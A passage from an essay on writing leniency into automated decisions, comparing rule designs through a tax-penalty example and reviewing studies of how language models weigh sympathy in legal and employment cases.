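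Zając suggests a narrower rule for places where a weapon is likely to encounter child soldiers. It could be ordered to capture them or use non-lethal force, and soldiers accompanying it could switch off its autonomous mode when a case was too difficult. He thinks machines might recognise child soldiers fairly easily, since a combatant below a certain height is very probably a child. A height limit is far easier to check than a man's future conduct, and an army that adopted one would be openly accepting a disadvantage instead of trying to show that there was none. The limit would also give the enemy a reason to use more children as spotters, because the drones would not kill them.

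## Ways of writing leniency into a machine

A height limit that protects child soldiers is a form of leniency that a machine can apply using a camera. Designers can write leniency in several other forms, which are easier to compare when nobody's life is at stake. Suppose a tax agency charges $500 for filing a return late and wants software to decide when to waive the penalty.

Ana and Ben each filed 20 days late, having spent ten days in hospital shortly before the deadline. Nothing else in their files is relevant to whether to be lenient. Clara also filed 20 days late. Her teenage son disappeared nine days before the deadline, and she has been searching for him ever since. The software's designers thought of illness, death and floods, but not of a missing child.

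The agency could give the software any of these instructions:

- A closed rule: waive the penalty if, in the 30 days before the deadline, the applicant spent at least seven days in hospital, the applicant's spouse, parent or child died, or an official disaster zone included the applicant's home. Otherwise collect it.
- A rule with open exceptions: collect the penalty unless one of those things happened, or something equally serious did.
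- A bare permission: the system may waive the penalty.
- A weighted cost: set the hardship of paying against the money, and do whatever scores higher.
- A random waiver: waive one penalty in three, by lot.
- A learned disposition: decide as the agency's officers have decided in the past.

### The closed rule

Under the closed rule, Ana and Ben get their waivers and Clara pays. The program has no field for a missing child, so it treats Clara like somebody who forgot.

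Even applicants like Ana and Ben depend on everyone reading the rule the same way. Suppose a man entered hospital at 6 p.m. on 24 March and left at 10 a.m. on 31 March. His stay covered six complete 24-hour periods, seven nights and eight calendar dates. A program that counts complete 24-hour periods will refuse him the waiver, while one that counts nights or dates will grant it. If two of the agency's offices commissioned their own programs, patients with identical stays could get different decisions under the same rule. The agency can solve this by defining "day", but someone has to notice the problem first.

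A program also can't choose to ignore a rule, as a lenient clerk might. In *LAWS and the Law*, an article about weapons meant to follow the law of war, Schieman (2024) contrasts a child, who can disobey a mother's rule about rinsing dishes and face the consequences, with a machine, which can't disobey an instruction to write 0 whenever it reads 1. Clara can get leniency under the closed rule only if someone changes it.

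### Exceptions that nobody has listed

An open exception allows the agency to help Clara if some part of the system can recognize that a missing son is as serious as a dead one. The ordinary logic of mathematics suits such a rule poorly, because a new fact never removes a conclusion. If everyone who files late pays, and Clara filed late, then she pays, whatever else the agency learns about her. In defeasible reasoning, new information can overturn that conclusion.

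*Aristotle's Original Idea For and Against Logic in the era of AI* (Kakas, 2025) connects this kind of reasoning with Aristotle's account of equity, which it calls leniency. A judge who corrects a law in an unusual case adds a qualification that the law lacked. People constantly add such qualifications in everyday life. If a man showers at home every morning, we conclude that he showered today, but we drop that conclusion when we learn that he has had no running water since last night.

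Kakas recommends modelling such reasoning as a debate between arguments of different strengths. Clara's case might go through these steps:

1. Clara filed late, so she pays.
2. Her son's disappearance kept her from filing. This argument beats the first because it takes in more of the facts, so the system withdraws its conclusion and waives the penalty.
3. A police report arrives, and according to it the boy came home after two days. The report defeats the second argument, and Clara pays after all.

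If the police report confirms that the boy came home but gives no date, the arguments on each side may be equally strong. Kakas counts it as an advantage that such a system can report a dilemma, with the reasons for each answer, instead of forcing a choice. The agency still has to decide what to do with dilemmas. It could send them to an official or decide in advance to resolve them all in the applicant's favor, which would itself be a small closed rule of leniency.

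The logic doesn't produce exceptions by itself. Somebody has to tell the system that a missing child is a reason to waive, and if the designers can enter only the exceptions they have thought of, Clara is no better off. AI researchers have known since the 1960s how hard it is to list all the circumstances in which an everyday generalisation fails. They call this the qualification problem.

Kakas suggests that large language models could now supply the missing knowledge. In a system named COGNICA, a language model handles the wording and the background facts, and a separate component weighs the arguments. Such a system could read Clara's letter, propose that her trouble is as grave as a bereavement, and check whether any argument defeats the proposal. This is probably the most promising way to cover her case, but it leaves the decisive comparison to the language model, and nobody has written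 down how to make that comparison. Kakas reports that COGNICA and a language model working alone usually reach the same conclusions but can explain them differently, so the explanation in the agency's letter to Clara may not be the only one available.

Ana and Ben still get their waivers under this rule, because their hospital stays are on the list. But people in Clara's position may be treated unequally. Two parents with missing children will get different answers if only one thinks to write to the agency.

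Kakas writes in a footnote that Aristotle's leniency has nothing to do with sympathy or pity and is purely a way of reasoning that corrects a failing law, which limits what the proposal can show about mercy. This account fits Clara, since a penalty meant to discourage neglect misses its purpose when it falls on a mother looking for her son, but it doesn't fit a man who neglected his return out of laziness and has since learned that he is dying. The law hasn't failed in his case, because the penalty is meant for neglect like his. A designer could still enter his illness as an argument that defeats the penalty, and the system would process it in the same way it processes a correction of the law. But the designer would have to decide which grounds for mercy to enter, because the structure doesn't determine them.

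### Why a bare permission does nothing

Under a bare permission, the system's goal determines whether it waives or collects, as with the debt-collecting program. If the agency's system aims to maximise revenue, it collects from Ana, Ben and Clara, exactly as it would if the agency had prohibited waivers. This happens even though the bare permission looks like the most faithful translation of mercy, since it leaves the system free to waive or to refuse.

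The same permission produces different results when the system has a different goal. If the goal is to close cases quickly, and a waiver takes one minute while collection takes fifteen, the system waives every penalty, including those of people who filed late on purpose. If the goal is high scores in the agency's satisfaction survey, the system may waive Ana's penalty because she usually answers surveys and collect from Ben because he never does. These systems all follow the rule, but none of them bases its decision on who was in hospital.

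Schieman helps explain this with an example from the philosopher Paul Boghossian. The rules of chess permit castling, a special move of the king and a rook, in certain positions. The permission guides a player only because the player wants to play well and so has a reason to castle in some positions and not in others. A chess program castles when this improves its chances of winning. A revenue program might likewise waive a small penalty to keep a large taxpayer from moving abroad.

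Giving the system Perry's second-order discretion, the freedom to choose which reasons to consider, would not solve the problem, because the program would still need some way to choose among reasons. A program built to raise revenue would choose the reasons that favour collecting. If two options score exactly the same, the result may depend on a trivial detail, such as which one the programmer typed first.

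A permission seems most valuable for Clara, because it covers situations nobody foresaw. But it only removes an obstacle to helping her.

### Making restraint the default

A designer can instead make the milder option the default and allow the harsher one only when something requires it. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, a component for armed robots, does this. It sits between the weapon and the part of the robot that proposes an attack, and it blocks lethal force unless the law and the robot's orders allow it and the robot is also obliged to use it.

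*In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* (Howard, 2023) describes how the design should behave. The robot carries the relevant parts of the law of war and the rules of engagement for its mission, and it can't fire unless it satisfies all of them or a human operator overrides the block. If it is uncertain about the target or which rules apply, it holds its fire. The philosopher Don Howard credits this to Arkin's "Ethical Adaptor", but the governor does the blocking. The publications page of Arkin's Mobile Robot Lab lists the two separately, and the title of the adaptor paper refers to behavioural changes derived from moral emotions.

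The governor leaves some room to spare a lawful target. If no order obliges the robot to attack a bathing soldier, it won't shoot him merely because the law allows it. The governor also blocks or alters only attacks proposed by another part of the robot, which a designer could build to propose fewer of them. But if the orders require an attack on everyone in the trench and the law allows it, the governor won't stop the shot, because it has no equivalent of Robert Graves's dislike of shooting a naked man.

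Commanders can add restrictions for particular places. In one of Arkin's scenarios, Taliban fighters have gathered in a cemetery for a funeral. Rules of engagement can include the coordinates of protected places, and a robot with the cemetery on its list would hold its fire there, even if it could lawfully attack the same men on the road home.

Protected symbols are a similar case. Howard argues that a machine can easily recognise a large red cross or red crescent on a roof, and that a drone on Arkin's model would not have fired on the Doctors without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which American forces attacked in October 2015. The claim about Kunduz is plausible if the drone's cameras could see the symbol or someone had entered the hospital's coordinates. Surrender is harder to recognise, for the reasons Sparrow gives. Howard admits that another army could build the same robot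 with firing as the default.

The tax agency could adopt the governor's default by listing reasons for harshness instead of reasons for leniency. It might tell the system to collect the penalty only from people who also filed late last year or who admit to having delayed on purpose. Ana and Ben have done neither, so they pay nothing. Clara also pays nothing, even though the designers still haven't thought about missing children. So does a man who delayed on purpose for the first time and doesn't admit it. With any closed list, someone bears the cost of cases the designers failed to foresee, and the agency can choose whether that is people like Clara, through penalties, or the public, through lost revenue.

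### Putting a price on hardship

A weighted cost gives the system a reason to be lenient, which the permission lacked. Suppose the agency values the deterrent effect of collecting a penalty at $100 on top of the $500 itself, measures hardship on a scale from 0 to 10, and sets a price of $100 on each point. Waiving scores 0, and collecting from someone with hardship *H* scores

500 + 100 − 100*H*.

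The system therefore waives the penalty whenever *H* is above 6. If it rates Ana and Ben at 7, collecting from either scores −100, and both get waivers. Clara's result depends on what goes into *H*. If the system calculates hardship from income, dependants and days in hospital, it may give her a 3, in which case collecting from her scores 300 and she pays. An official who knew about her son might have rated her hardship at 9.

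This form handles combinations of hardships better than the closed rule does. Someone who spent four days in hospital, lost a job and was looking after a sick father meets none of the conditions on the agency's list, but the three misfortunes together could push the score above 6. Anyone who reads the formula can also see that the agency will cause six points of hardship to collect $500, whereas an official who uses a permission harshly never has to say how much hardship would have changed the decision.

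Small changes in the price can have large effects, however. If the agency lowers it from $100 to $80 a point, the score for collecting from someone with a hardship of 7 becomes 40, and people like Ana have to pay. If the price changes after Ana applies in March but before Ben applies in April, she keeps her $500 and he doesn't. A budget office could make the change without anybody deciding that hospital patients deserve less leniency.

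Kakas has a more basic objection to maximising a single score. Ethical problems involve competing considerations, and Kakas thinks Aristotle looked for solutions that are acceptable on each of them, even if they are best on none. An agency that followed this advice might cap both the hardship it imposes on anyone and the total sum it waives, and accept any policy within those limits. These limits are again constraints, and in a year with a great many hospital patients, the agency could not meet both.

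### Forgiving at random

A lottery can treat Ana and Ben differently for no reason. If each has a one-in-three chance of a waiver, there is a four-in-nine chance that exactly one of them will get it. The lottery also gives the same one-in-three chance to Clara and to a man who didn't bother to file on time.

Random forgiveness nevertheless has respectable theoretical support from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect, each without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets a reward *R*, and if both defect, each gets a smaller payoff *P*. If only one defects, the defector gets the largest payoff, *T*, and the cooperator gets the smallest, *S*. The usual values of *T*, *R*, *P* and *S* are 5, 3, 1 and 0.

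Tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, won two computer tournaments organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Its weakness is that it can't recover from accidents. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and the feud goes on until another mistake ends it. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that performance falls drastically even when mistakes are extremely rare. Two such players average 2.25 points a round instead of 3 if they are as likely to cooperate by mistake as to defect by mistake, however rare the mistakes are, according to a formula in *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, 2015).

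Molander's remedy was to add some unconditional generosity. Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and after a defection it still cooperates with probability *q*. If *q* is 1/3, a feud between two generous players has a one-in-three chance of ending each round, so an accidental defection leads to two retaliations on average. A higher *q* would end feuds sooner but make the player easier to exploit.

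In *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Akin (2012) proved a general theorem that implies the limit on *q*. A player who forgives too often will lose to at least one of two simple opponents, so it is enough to ensure that neither can profit.

The first opponent always defects. It gets *T* in the rounds when the generous player forgives and *P* in the others. This is no better than steady cooperation if

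*qT* + (1 − *q*)*P* ≤ *R*, which gives *q* ≤ (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*).

With the usual payoffs, the limit is 2/4, or 1/2.

The second opponent is subtler. It defects once while both players are cooperating, then cooperates until peace returns, and then defects again. Each defection gains it *T* − *R*. In the next round it cooperates, and with probability 1 − *q* the generous player punishes it, which costs it *R* − *S*. After that both players cooperate again. The trick doesn't pay if

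*T* − *R* ≤ (1 − *q*)(*R* − *S*), which gives *q* ≤ 1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*).

With the usual payoffs, the limit is 1 − 2/3, or 1/3. A player who wants to be safe from both opponents has to respect the lower limit:

*q* = min{1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*), (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*)} = min{1/3, 1/2} = 1/3.

The software library egttools includes a generous tit-for-tat player that forgives at exactly this rate.

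When *q* is above 1/3, an opponent who cheats occasionally averages more than the 3 points a round that honest players get. If *q* is 1/2, that opponent averages 3.2 points, while the player who keeps forgiving it averages 2.2. Above 1/2, even an opponent who never cooperates averages more than 3.

Núñez Rodríguez and Neves describe a 1992 computer experiment by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund in which 100 strategies competed and the more successful ones spread. At first the strategy closest to constant defection seemed certain to win. Then a near-copy of tit-for-tat began to displace it, and much later a generous strategy with *q* close to 1/3 replaced all the others. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves proved a similar result for a simplified population of constant defectors, near-copies of tit-for-tat and generous players. Generous players with *q* up to the limit can take over completely. If *q*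 is somewhat above the limit, with payoffs like these, defectors can still die out, but the generous players have to share the population with the near-copies of tit-for-tat.

The figure of one in three is specific to the game with Ana, but the reasoning behind it also applies to a tax agency. The lower limit is one minus the ratio of the gain from a single defection to the loss from a single punishment. Suppose a taxpayer would gain $200 by filing late on purpose. If the agency waives the $500 penalty at random with probability *q*, he expects to pay (1 − *q*) × $500, which exceeds his gain only while *q* is below 0.6. If he would gain $400, *q* has to be below 0.2. Above the limit, he can expect to gain by filing late.

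A strategy can also forgive without using chance if it keeps track of who was at fault. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) discusses contrite tit-for-tat, in which a player who defects without provocation loses good standing. That player then cooperates and accepts one retaliation, after which both are in good standing again and no feud starts. The strategy copes well with players who make the wrong move by accident, but badly with players who misread a move, because each may then think the other is to blame. A tax agency that restored people's good standing after they paid one penalty would face the same difficulty whenever its records wrongly showed a return as late.

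Forgiveness also becomes harder when one relationship affects another. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* (Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues, 2018) models players who have several partners and sometimes treat one according to what another has just done. If everyone else plays strict tit-for-tat, a single constant defector eventually turns the whole group into defectors. Generous players resist this better. In a group of 16 where everybody plays everybody and the generous players forgive one defection in three, they do better on average than the lone defector until these mix-ups affect about 41 per cent of decisions. But as mix-ups become more common, the group has to be less generous to keep doing better than a defector.

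An official who has just caught somebody lying may be harder on the next person in the queue. A program that handles each case separately avoids this, unless its designers let it adjust its behaviour after each one.

### Learning from past decisions

The agency can train a program on its officers' past decisions instead of writing a rule for when to waive a penalty. Suppose the officers have handled 1,000 hospital cases like Ana's and waived the penalty in 800 of them. The trained program estimates an 80 per cent chance of a waiver for Ana and the same for Ben. If it waives the penalty whenever the estimate is above 50 per cent, Ana, Ben and all similar patients get waivers, including those a stricter officer would have refused. The program is fairer than the officers in that it treats similar cases alike.

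The same threshold can also eliminate leniency. If the officers waived 400 out of 1,000 penalties for people who were caring for a sick relative, the program will waive none. The designer could make it imitate the officers more closely by randomly waiving 80 per cent of the penalties in hospital cases and 40 per cent in the others. But Ana and Ben would then face a lottery again, and about one such pair in three would get different answers.

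If the program reads only a form with boxes for hospital stays and deaths, Clara's case looks like the many in which people simply forgot, and the program will probably do what the officers did in those cases. If it reads her letter, it may connect a missing son with the bereavements in its training examples. Schieman doubts that such systems can be relied on in new situations, because they are better at filling gaps between familiar cases than at going beyond them. That was a reasonable description of machine learning a few years ago, but language models have since become much better at unfamiliar problems, and a current one would have no trouble understanding Clara's letter. However, a disposition learned from other people's cases may not give her trouble the weight that a careful officer would.

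Schieman's other objection has held up better. A program trained on lawful decisions learns only a close approximation of the law. A weapon controlled by such a program could avoid targeting civilians only when other things are equal, rather than always. Similarly, the agency's officers may never have penalised anyone in a coma, and the program may have learned that pattern. But nobody can tell from its record whether it would still follow the pattern for a patient in a coma who had also filed late four years running.

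Howard defends learned habits for autonomous weapons because no set of rules covers every contingency. He and others want to supplement Arkin's rules with a moral capacity that the machine develops through training, much as children develop theirs. Arkin objects that such a system can't reconstruct a justification for its choices and that its operators can't reliably predict it. Howard replies that people are unpredictable too, and that the reasons they give for moral choices are mostly rationalisations after the fact. This is a fair reply to someone who holds machines to a higher standard than soldiers, but it is weaker for a public agency, which has to give reasons that an applicant can challenge. If a refusal letter contains a rationalisation, the applicant may spend months appealing against a reason that had no influence on the decision.

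A learned disposition also preserves past norms. Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, point out that methods that infer values from people's behaviour can fail when norms shift. If the agency's officers were harsh for twenty years and a new minister wants them to be kinder, the program will still learn harshness from their old decisions. The officers can change their practice within a day of reading a memo, but to change the program, someone has to find or invent examples of a leniency that the agency has hardly ever shown.

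### Written principles for a trained model

Developers of language models have tried to combine a learned disposition with a written text. Laukkonen and colleagues describe Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022. The developers write a list of principles, called a constitution. The model produces an answer, criticises it against the principles and revises it. OpenAI's deliberative alignment is a related method, in which a model learns to consult a written policy while reasoning, before it answers.

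The tax agency's constitution might include a principle that nobody should pay a penalty when a grave misfortune kept them from filing, and another that the agency should treat similar cases alike. A model might draft a letter telling Clara to pay, compare it with the first principle, and replace it with a waiver. Like the open exception, the text can be applied to misfortunes that nobody imagined when writing it. If the minister wants more leniency, someone can amend the text instead of collecting new examples.

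Laukkonen and colleagues count it as an advantage that people can easily inspect and amend a constitution. This is true of the text, but reading it doesn't show how much weight the model will give to the word "grave". Schieman makes a similar point about the law of war, where a duty to take all "reasonable" precautions can be strict or lax, depending entirely on how high a standard the reader attaches to that word.

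The agency could keep a few fixed rules alongside the principles. Laukkonen and colleagues also describe constitutional classifiers, separate programs that check a model's output and block anything that breaks the written rules. The agency could use one to block every penalty notice to anyone who was in hospital on the day of the deadline. If Ana and Ben were still in hospital that day, they would be guaranteed not to receive a notice, and the model's judgement would matter only for people the rule didn't cover.

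Laukkonen and colleagues think rules imposed from outside are too brittle for very capable systems. They would rather build in boundless care, an idea they take from Buddhist ethics, meaning an unconditional and impartial concern for the flourishing of all beings. A system with that disposition would have a reason to help Clara, which the bare permission didn't provide. But it would care equally about the taxpayers who make up the lost $500, so care alone doesn't determine how lenient it should be.

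The wording of a case matters more with a written constitution than with any of the other forms. Two mothers of missing sons could describe the same events, one in three fluent pages and the other in two misspelled lines, and the model might classify only the first mother's misfortune as grave. The agency could check for this by giving the model the same case many times in different words and counting the waivers.

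## How language models treat pleas for leniency

Researchers have run similar tests on language models, changing details of a case such as how much the defendant regrets what he did. One of the most detailed tests concerns a legal question to which the defendant's regret was irrelevant, so it is better evidence of whether a model follows the law than of whether it shows mercy.

### A war-crimes appeal

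In an experiment published in 2016, the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn asked 31 US federal judges to decide an appeal based on the case of Momčilo Perišić. An international tribunal had convicted Perišić, the Yugoslav army's chief of staff, of aiding war crimes by Bosnian Serb forces. The appeal depended on whether someone who supplies an army is guilty of aiding its crimes only if he specifically directed his help towards them.

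Spamann and Klöhn varied which precedent and which defendant each judge saw. One precedent required specific direction, which favoured reversing the conviction, and the other did not, which favoured upholding it. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The judges were more likely to uphold Vuković's conviction than Horvat's, while the precedent had no statistically significant effect on their decisions. When 91 law students later did the same exercise, they mostly followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character.

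In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and ran each of the four versions 25 times. The trial judgment was too long for the model, so they first had it summarise the judgment and the precedent. It read the agreed facts and both sides' briefs in full. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more or less often GPT-4o upheld the conviction than each human group did.

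| Defendant | Precedent favours | Compared with judges | Compared with students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Upholding | +60 | +9 |
| Unsympathetic | Upholding | −4 | +4 |
| Sympathetic | Reversing | −3 | +20 |
| Unsympathetic | Reversing | −16 | +11 |

GPT-4o upheld Horvat's conviction all 25 times when the precedent supported it, while about 40 per cent of the judges did. This 60-point difference is the only statistically significant one. The 31 judges were split across four versions, so each of their figures comes from about eight people, and the true gap could be much smaller or larger. The small sample may also explain why the judges upheld the conviction more often when the precedent favoured reversing it.

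Neither GPT-4o nor the judges mentioned sympathy when explaining their decisions. GPT-4o referred to precedent in 99 per cent of its explanations, and the judges did so in 61 per cent of theirs. If sympathy did influence the judges, a defendant who failed to arouse it could not have learned this from their explanations.

The 100 runs also all come from one model with some randomness in its output, so they are not equivalent to 100 judges. When Posner and Saran repeated the runs with the same settings, 24 came out differently, although the overall pattern held.

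### Asking the model for sympathy

Posner and Saran then told GPT-4o that real judges often consider how sympathetic a defendant is, and that it should too. Its decisions still did not differ significantly between Horvat and Vuković. Its explanations often acknowledged Horvat's work for reconciliation but dismissed it, in one case because these efforts did not "mitigate the severity of his actions during the war". The instruction did make the model stop responding to the precedent and uphold more convictions. Asking it to consider the defendant's regret in particular made no significant difference.

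In another attempt, Posner and Saran used *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, a 1949 article in which the legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined five judges disagreeing about trapped cavers who had killed and eaten a companion. GPT-4o predicted that two of Fuller's judges would reverse Horvat's conviction, two would uphold it and one would be unable to decide. But when told to adopt each judge's philosophy itself, it upheld the conviction every time. Even as a legal realist, who thinks judges do and should look beyond formal rules, it defended Horvat's conviction as good policy.

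Sympathy affected GPT-4o's decisions only when the prompt asked it to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar. Posner and Saran say that this brought the model closer to the human judges. But they describe GPT-4o as more likely to endorse the sympathetic defendant's conviction, the opposite of what the judges did.

Posner and Saran also tested six other models and varied a setting that controls how random the output is. In 12 of 14 replications, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant at both settings, and GPT-4.1 did so at one. Gemini 2.5 Pro disfavoured him at one setting, and Gemini 3 Pro showed no effect. Posner and Saran suggest that some newer models detected subtle cues that the summaries given to GPT-4o left out. By their own account, though, the details about the two men appeared only in the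 facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o read in full. GPT-4o also cited Horvat's reconciliation work when they asked it to consider sympathy, so it seems to have detected the cues but given them no weight.

### What obedience to law leaves open

A man's regret after a war is irrelevant to what a statute on aiding crimes requires, and the court in this case was not choosing a sentence. Murphy, who thinks judges should ignore irrelevant facts, would presumably say that GPT-4o behaved properly and the judges did not. Posner and Saran mention one possible exception, which is that remorse might be evidence of the defendant's intent at the time, but neither the judges nor the model made that argument. The experiment therefore can't show how GPT-4o would act if the law allowed leniency, as when choosing a sentence within a range or deciding whether to waive a penalty.

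Posner and Saran take the model's resemblance to students as a sign that it judges worse than professionals. "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner asked in an April 2026 lecture, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Their argument assumes that judges differ from students here because they are wiser. Experience may teach judges when a rule needs correcting, but it may also make them more confident about ignoring rules they dislike, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

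Obeying the law can make a decision-maker more lenient. Posner and Saran discuss a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues of bail in New York, where the law allowed judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee. A statistical model that predicted this risk could have cut the number of people jailed by 41.9 per cent without any increase in crime, partly because many judges also considered how serious the charge was.

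### A standard that left some room

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) came closer to testing how a model uses discretion. They repeated an experiment by Spamann and Daniel Klerman in which 61 federal judges decided which state's law applied to a car accident. Beatrice Parker was severely injured in a car driven by her friend Gary Rodgers. Nebraska law would give her $750,000 for pain and other non-financial harm, while Kansas law capped the amount at $250,000.

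For judges sitting in Wyoming, a rule made the place of the accident decisive. Those sitting in South Dakota had a looser standard, which pointed them to whichever state had the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both friends lived at the time. They also varied which friend was more sympathetic by changing details such as whether someone worked as a paramedic or sold drugs.

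GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, and the judges gave it 52 per cent of the time. Sympathy for either party had no significant effect on the model or the judges.

The judges tended to avoid the cap. Only 31 per cent applied it, although the expected answer required it in 46 per cent of their cases, and they avoided it more often under the standard than under the rule. Posner and Saran suggest that many thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman full compensation. They also doubt that every unexpected answer under the standard was an error, because South Dakota law lets a court weigh other connections. One judge chose Kansas law partly because the friends had rented the car and Parker had received her treatment in that state, a decision that would have cost her $500,000.

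Avoiding the cap is closer to equity than to mercy, since the judges were correcting a law they thought treated a victim unfairly. It isn't merciful to Rodgers, who would have to pay about half of the larger award himself. But the experiment shows how models use a standard that arguably leaves the result open. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the textbook answer every time, whereas GPT-4o and two Llama 4 models sometimes avoided the cap, as the judges did. If other stronger models behave like GPT-5, a designer who writes an open standard in the hope of occasional leniency may get the most conventional reading in every case.

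### Pleas that could lawfully help

A criminal jury has more freedom to respond to a plea. If a woman stabs her partner during a fight, jurors may have to choose between murder, manslaughter and acquittal on grounds of self-defence, and her account can properly affect their choice.

In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) used a language model to write 500 disputed cases, which a practising lawyer reviewed. Twenty models then played jurors with various backgrounds and political views. Each simulated juror decided a case with and without a statement of about 15 sentences, in which the defendant appealed for sympathy, justified the act, expressed remorse or combined these. An expert rated the severity of each possible verdict from 0 (acquittal) to 15 (the most serious crime).

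For most models, the statement left between 70 and 80 per cent of verdicts unchanged. It made 15 of the 20 models harsher on average. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a milder verdict in 8 per cent of comparisons and a harsher one in 14 per cent, while Gemini 3 Flash was milder in 15 per cent and harsher in 5 per cent. The average changes were small, at most about 0.6 points on the 15-point scale and about 0.1 for GPT-5.5.

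Wu compares this with research on human jurors, who may take an emotional plea as a sign of guilt. The content of the statements could also explain some of it. In one, the defendant says that her partner came at her with a bottle and that she reacted. She is explaining the stabbing but also admitting to it, so a juror who had doubted the evidence might then reasonably convict her.

The models were also assigned roles. A model asked to decide as a conservative juror may return a harsh verdict because it predicts that such a person would be harsh. Wu found that the simulated jurors were generally more lenient towards defendants whose backgrounds resembled their own. This may be a realistic imitation of people, but it would be a bad way to decide who receives leniency. The finding also doesn't show how the same models would decide without an assigned role.

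In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on sentencing, using the facts of Chinese criminal cases. They changed one detail at a time that should have made no legal difference, such as the defendant's sex or whether the court broadcast the trial. They excluded cases in which the detail might matter, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case. All the models showed serious unfairness, and bias was strongest for personal characteristics. More accurate predictions of the courts' actual sentences were associated with more bias, so teaching a model leniency from past decisions may also teach it bias.

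This is compatible with the perfect scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro in the accident case because the tasks are different. Klerman and Spamann's question had one expected answer, while a prison term is a number within a range, so an irrelevant detail can add or remove a few months without breaking any rule. Courts usually show leniency within such a range. A model that follows a clear legal test perfectly might therefore still treat similar offenders differently when it chooses a sentence.

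A model can also recognise a ground for leniency without acting on it. *ChJGBench* (2026), a set of tests for Chinese judgments written by models, includes a check on whether the reasoning recognises at least one circumstance that supports leniency, such as voluntary surrender, remorse, compensation or the victim's forgiveness. A judgment that counted remorse in the offender's favour and then imposed the maximum sentence would pass this check. To find out whether remorse affected the sentence, a tester would have to remove it from the facts and compare the sentences.

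### The remorseful employee

A manager deciding whether to dismiss someone often has more freedom than a court. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) tests whether models contradict themselves when the emphasis of a question changes. In one of its four test cases, company policy requires dismissal after repeated violations, and an employee who meets the criteria has shown genuine remorse and is in difficult personal circumstances.

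For each case, the researchers wrote three prompts in the spirit of each of three ethical theories. Deontology judges acts by duties and rules, utilitarianism by their consequences, and virtue ethics by the character they express. The researchers gave the prompts to three small open models, translated the answers into logical formulas, and looked for conflicts between answers given under the same theory. For each case, each model therefore produced three pairs of answers per theory, or nine pairs in all.

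In the employee's case, they found no conflicts under deontology, three under utilitarianism and one under virtue ethics. The highest rate in the study was seven of nine pairs (78 per cent), in another case about lying to a mother with dementia who has forgotten that her husband is dead.

One of the virtue prompts describes leniency towards the employee as an act of mercy, and another describes dismissing him as a show of steadfastness and integrity. Both include the question "Is this morally correct?" Llama-3.1-8B's response to the first was that leniency could be right if the company values compassion, but that dismissal might be the only right option if it values strict adherence to policy. Its response to the second was that dismissal might be justifiable, but that the manager should first explore alternatives, such as extra support.

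Nokhiz and colleagues call this a contradiction because the first answer allows a strict company to dismiss him without exploring alternatives. But the first answer doesn't mention alternatives, so the conflict depends on the researchers' interpretation. Their results table also records no conflict for this model in this case. It seems more important that both answers make the decision depend on the company's values, so neither would help a manager who wanted to know whether remorse should save the man's job.

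The evidence is weak because the counts are very small and much stronger models are now available. The prompts also differ in substance, since one defends leniency and the other defends dismissal. Still, two managers who describe the same employee should get compatible advice, whether they ask if mercy is right or if firmness is right. A company could test a current model by asking both questions and requiring a decision each time.

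### The right to be an exception

Even a consistent answer may not satisfy an employee who thinks his case is different. *Empathy and the Right to Be an Exception* (Kidder, D'Cruz and Varshney, 2024) discusses a right that Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan defended in 2023, the right to be an exception to a rule based on data. The decision-maker must take seriously the possibility that this person differs in some important way from the people he resembles, though the right doesn't guarantee a favourable result. Kidder and his co-authors see the same respect for individuals in *Woodson*, where the Supreme Court rejected automatic death sentences.

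In one example, GPT-4 was given a case in which an employer had rejected a job candidate because of a gap in employment, and the candidate explained that the gap came from caring for a terminally ill parent. GPT-4 listed considerations on both sides. When asked what it would do if it had to choose, it leaned towards reconsidering the candidate, particularly if the rest of the résumé was impressive.

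The employer here was free to be lenient, and GPT-4 recommended leniency. This fits the idea that GPT-4o was strict with Horvat because it was applying the law, not because models are strict about everything. But this is a single exchange with a different model. Kidder and colleagues didn't ask about a candidate with a weaker excuse, so GPT-4 might have recommended reconsidering almost anyone.

They accept that a capable model could honour the right if it only means that people can explain their circumstances and have the explanation count. They think it may mean more, and use the example of a lender who decides loans by picking 0 or 1 at random. An applicant with an excellent excuse for a bad credit record might get the loan, but only by luck, because the excuse did not affect the decision. Honouring the right therefore depends on how the lender decides as well as on the result.

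A language model can pass this test. If deleting the parent's illness from the candidate's letter changes the model's answer, the illness played a part in the decision. Kidder and colleagues need a further argument to show that something is still missing, and they find it in three ways of understanding another person:

- correlation, which predicts what someone thinks or will do from the records of similar people
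- theory, which applies general ideas about how beliefs and desires cause behaviour
- empathy, which involves sharing some of the person's feelings and imagining the situation from their point of view, without losing one's own

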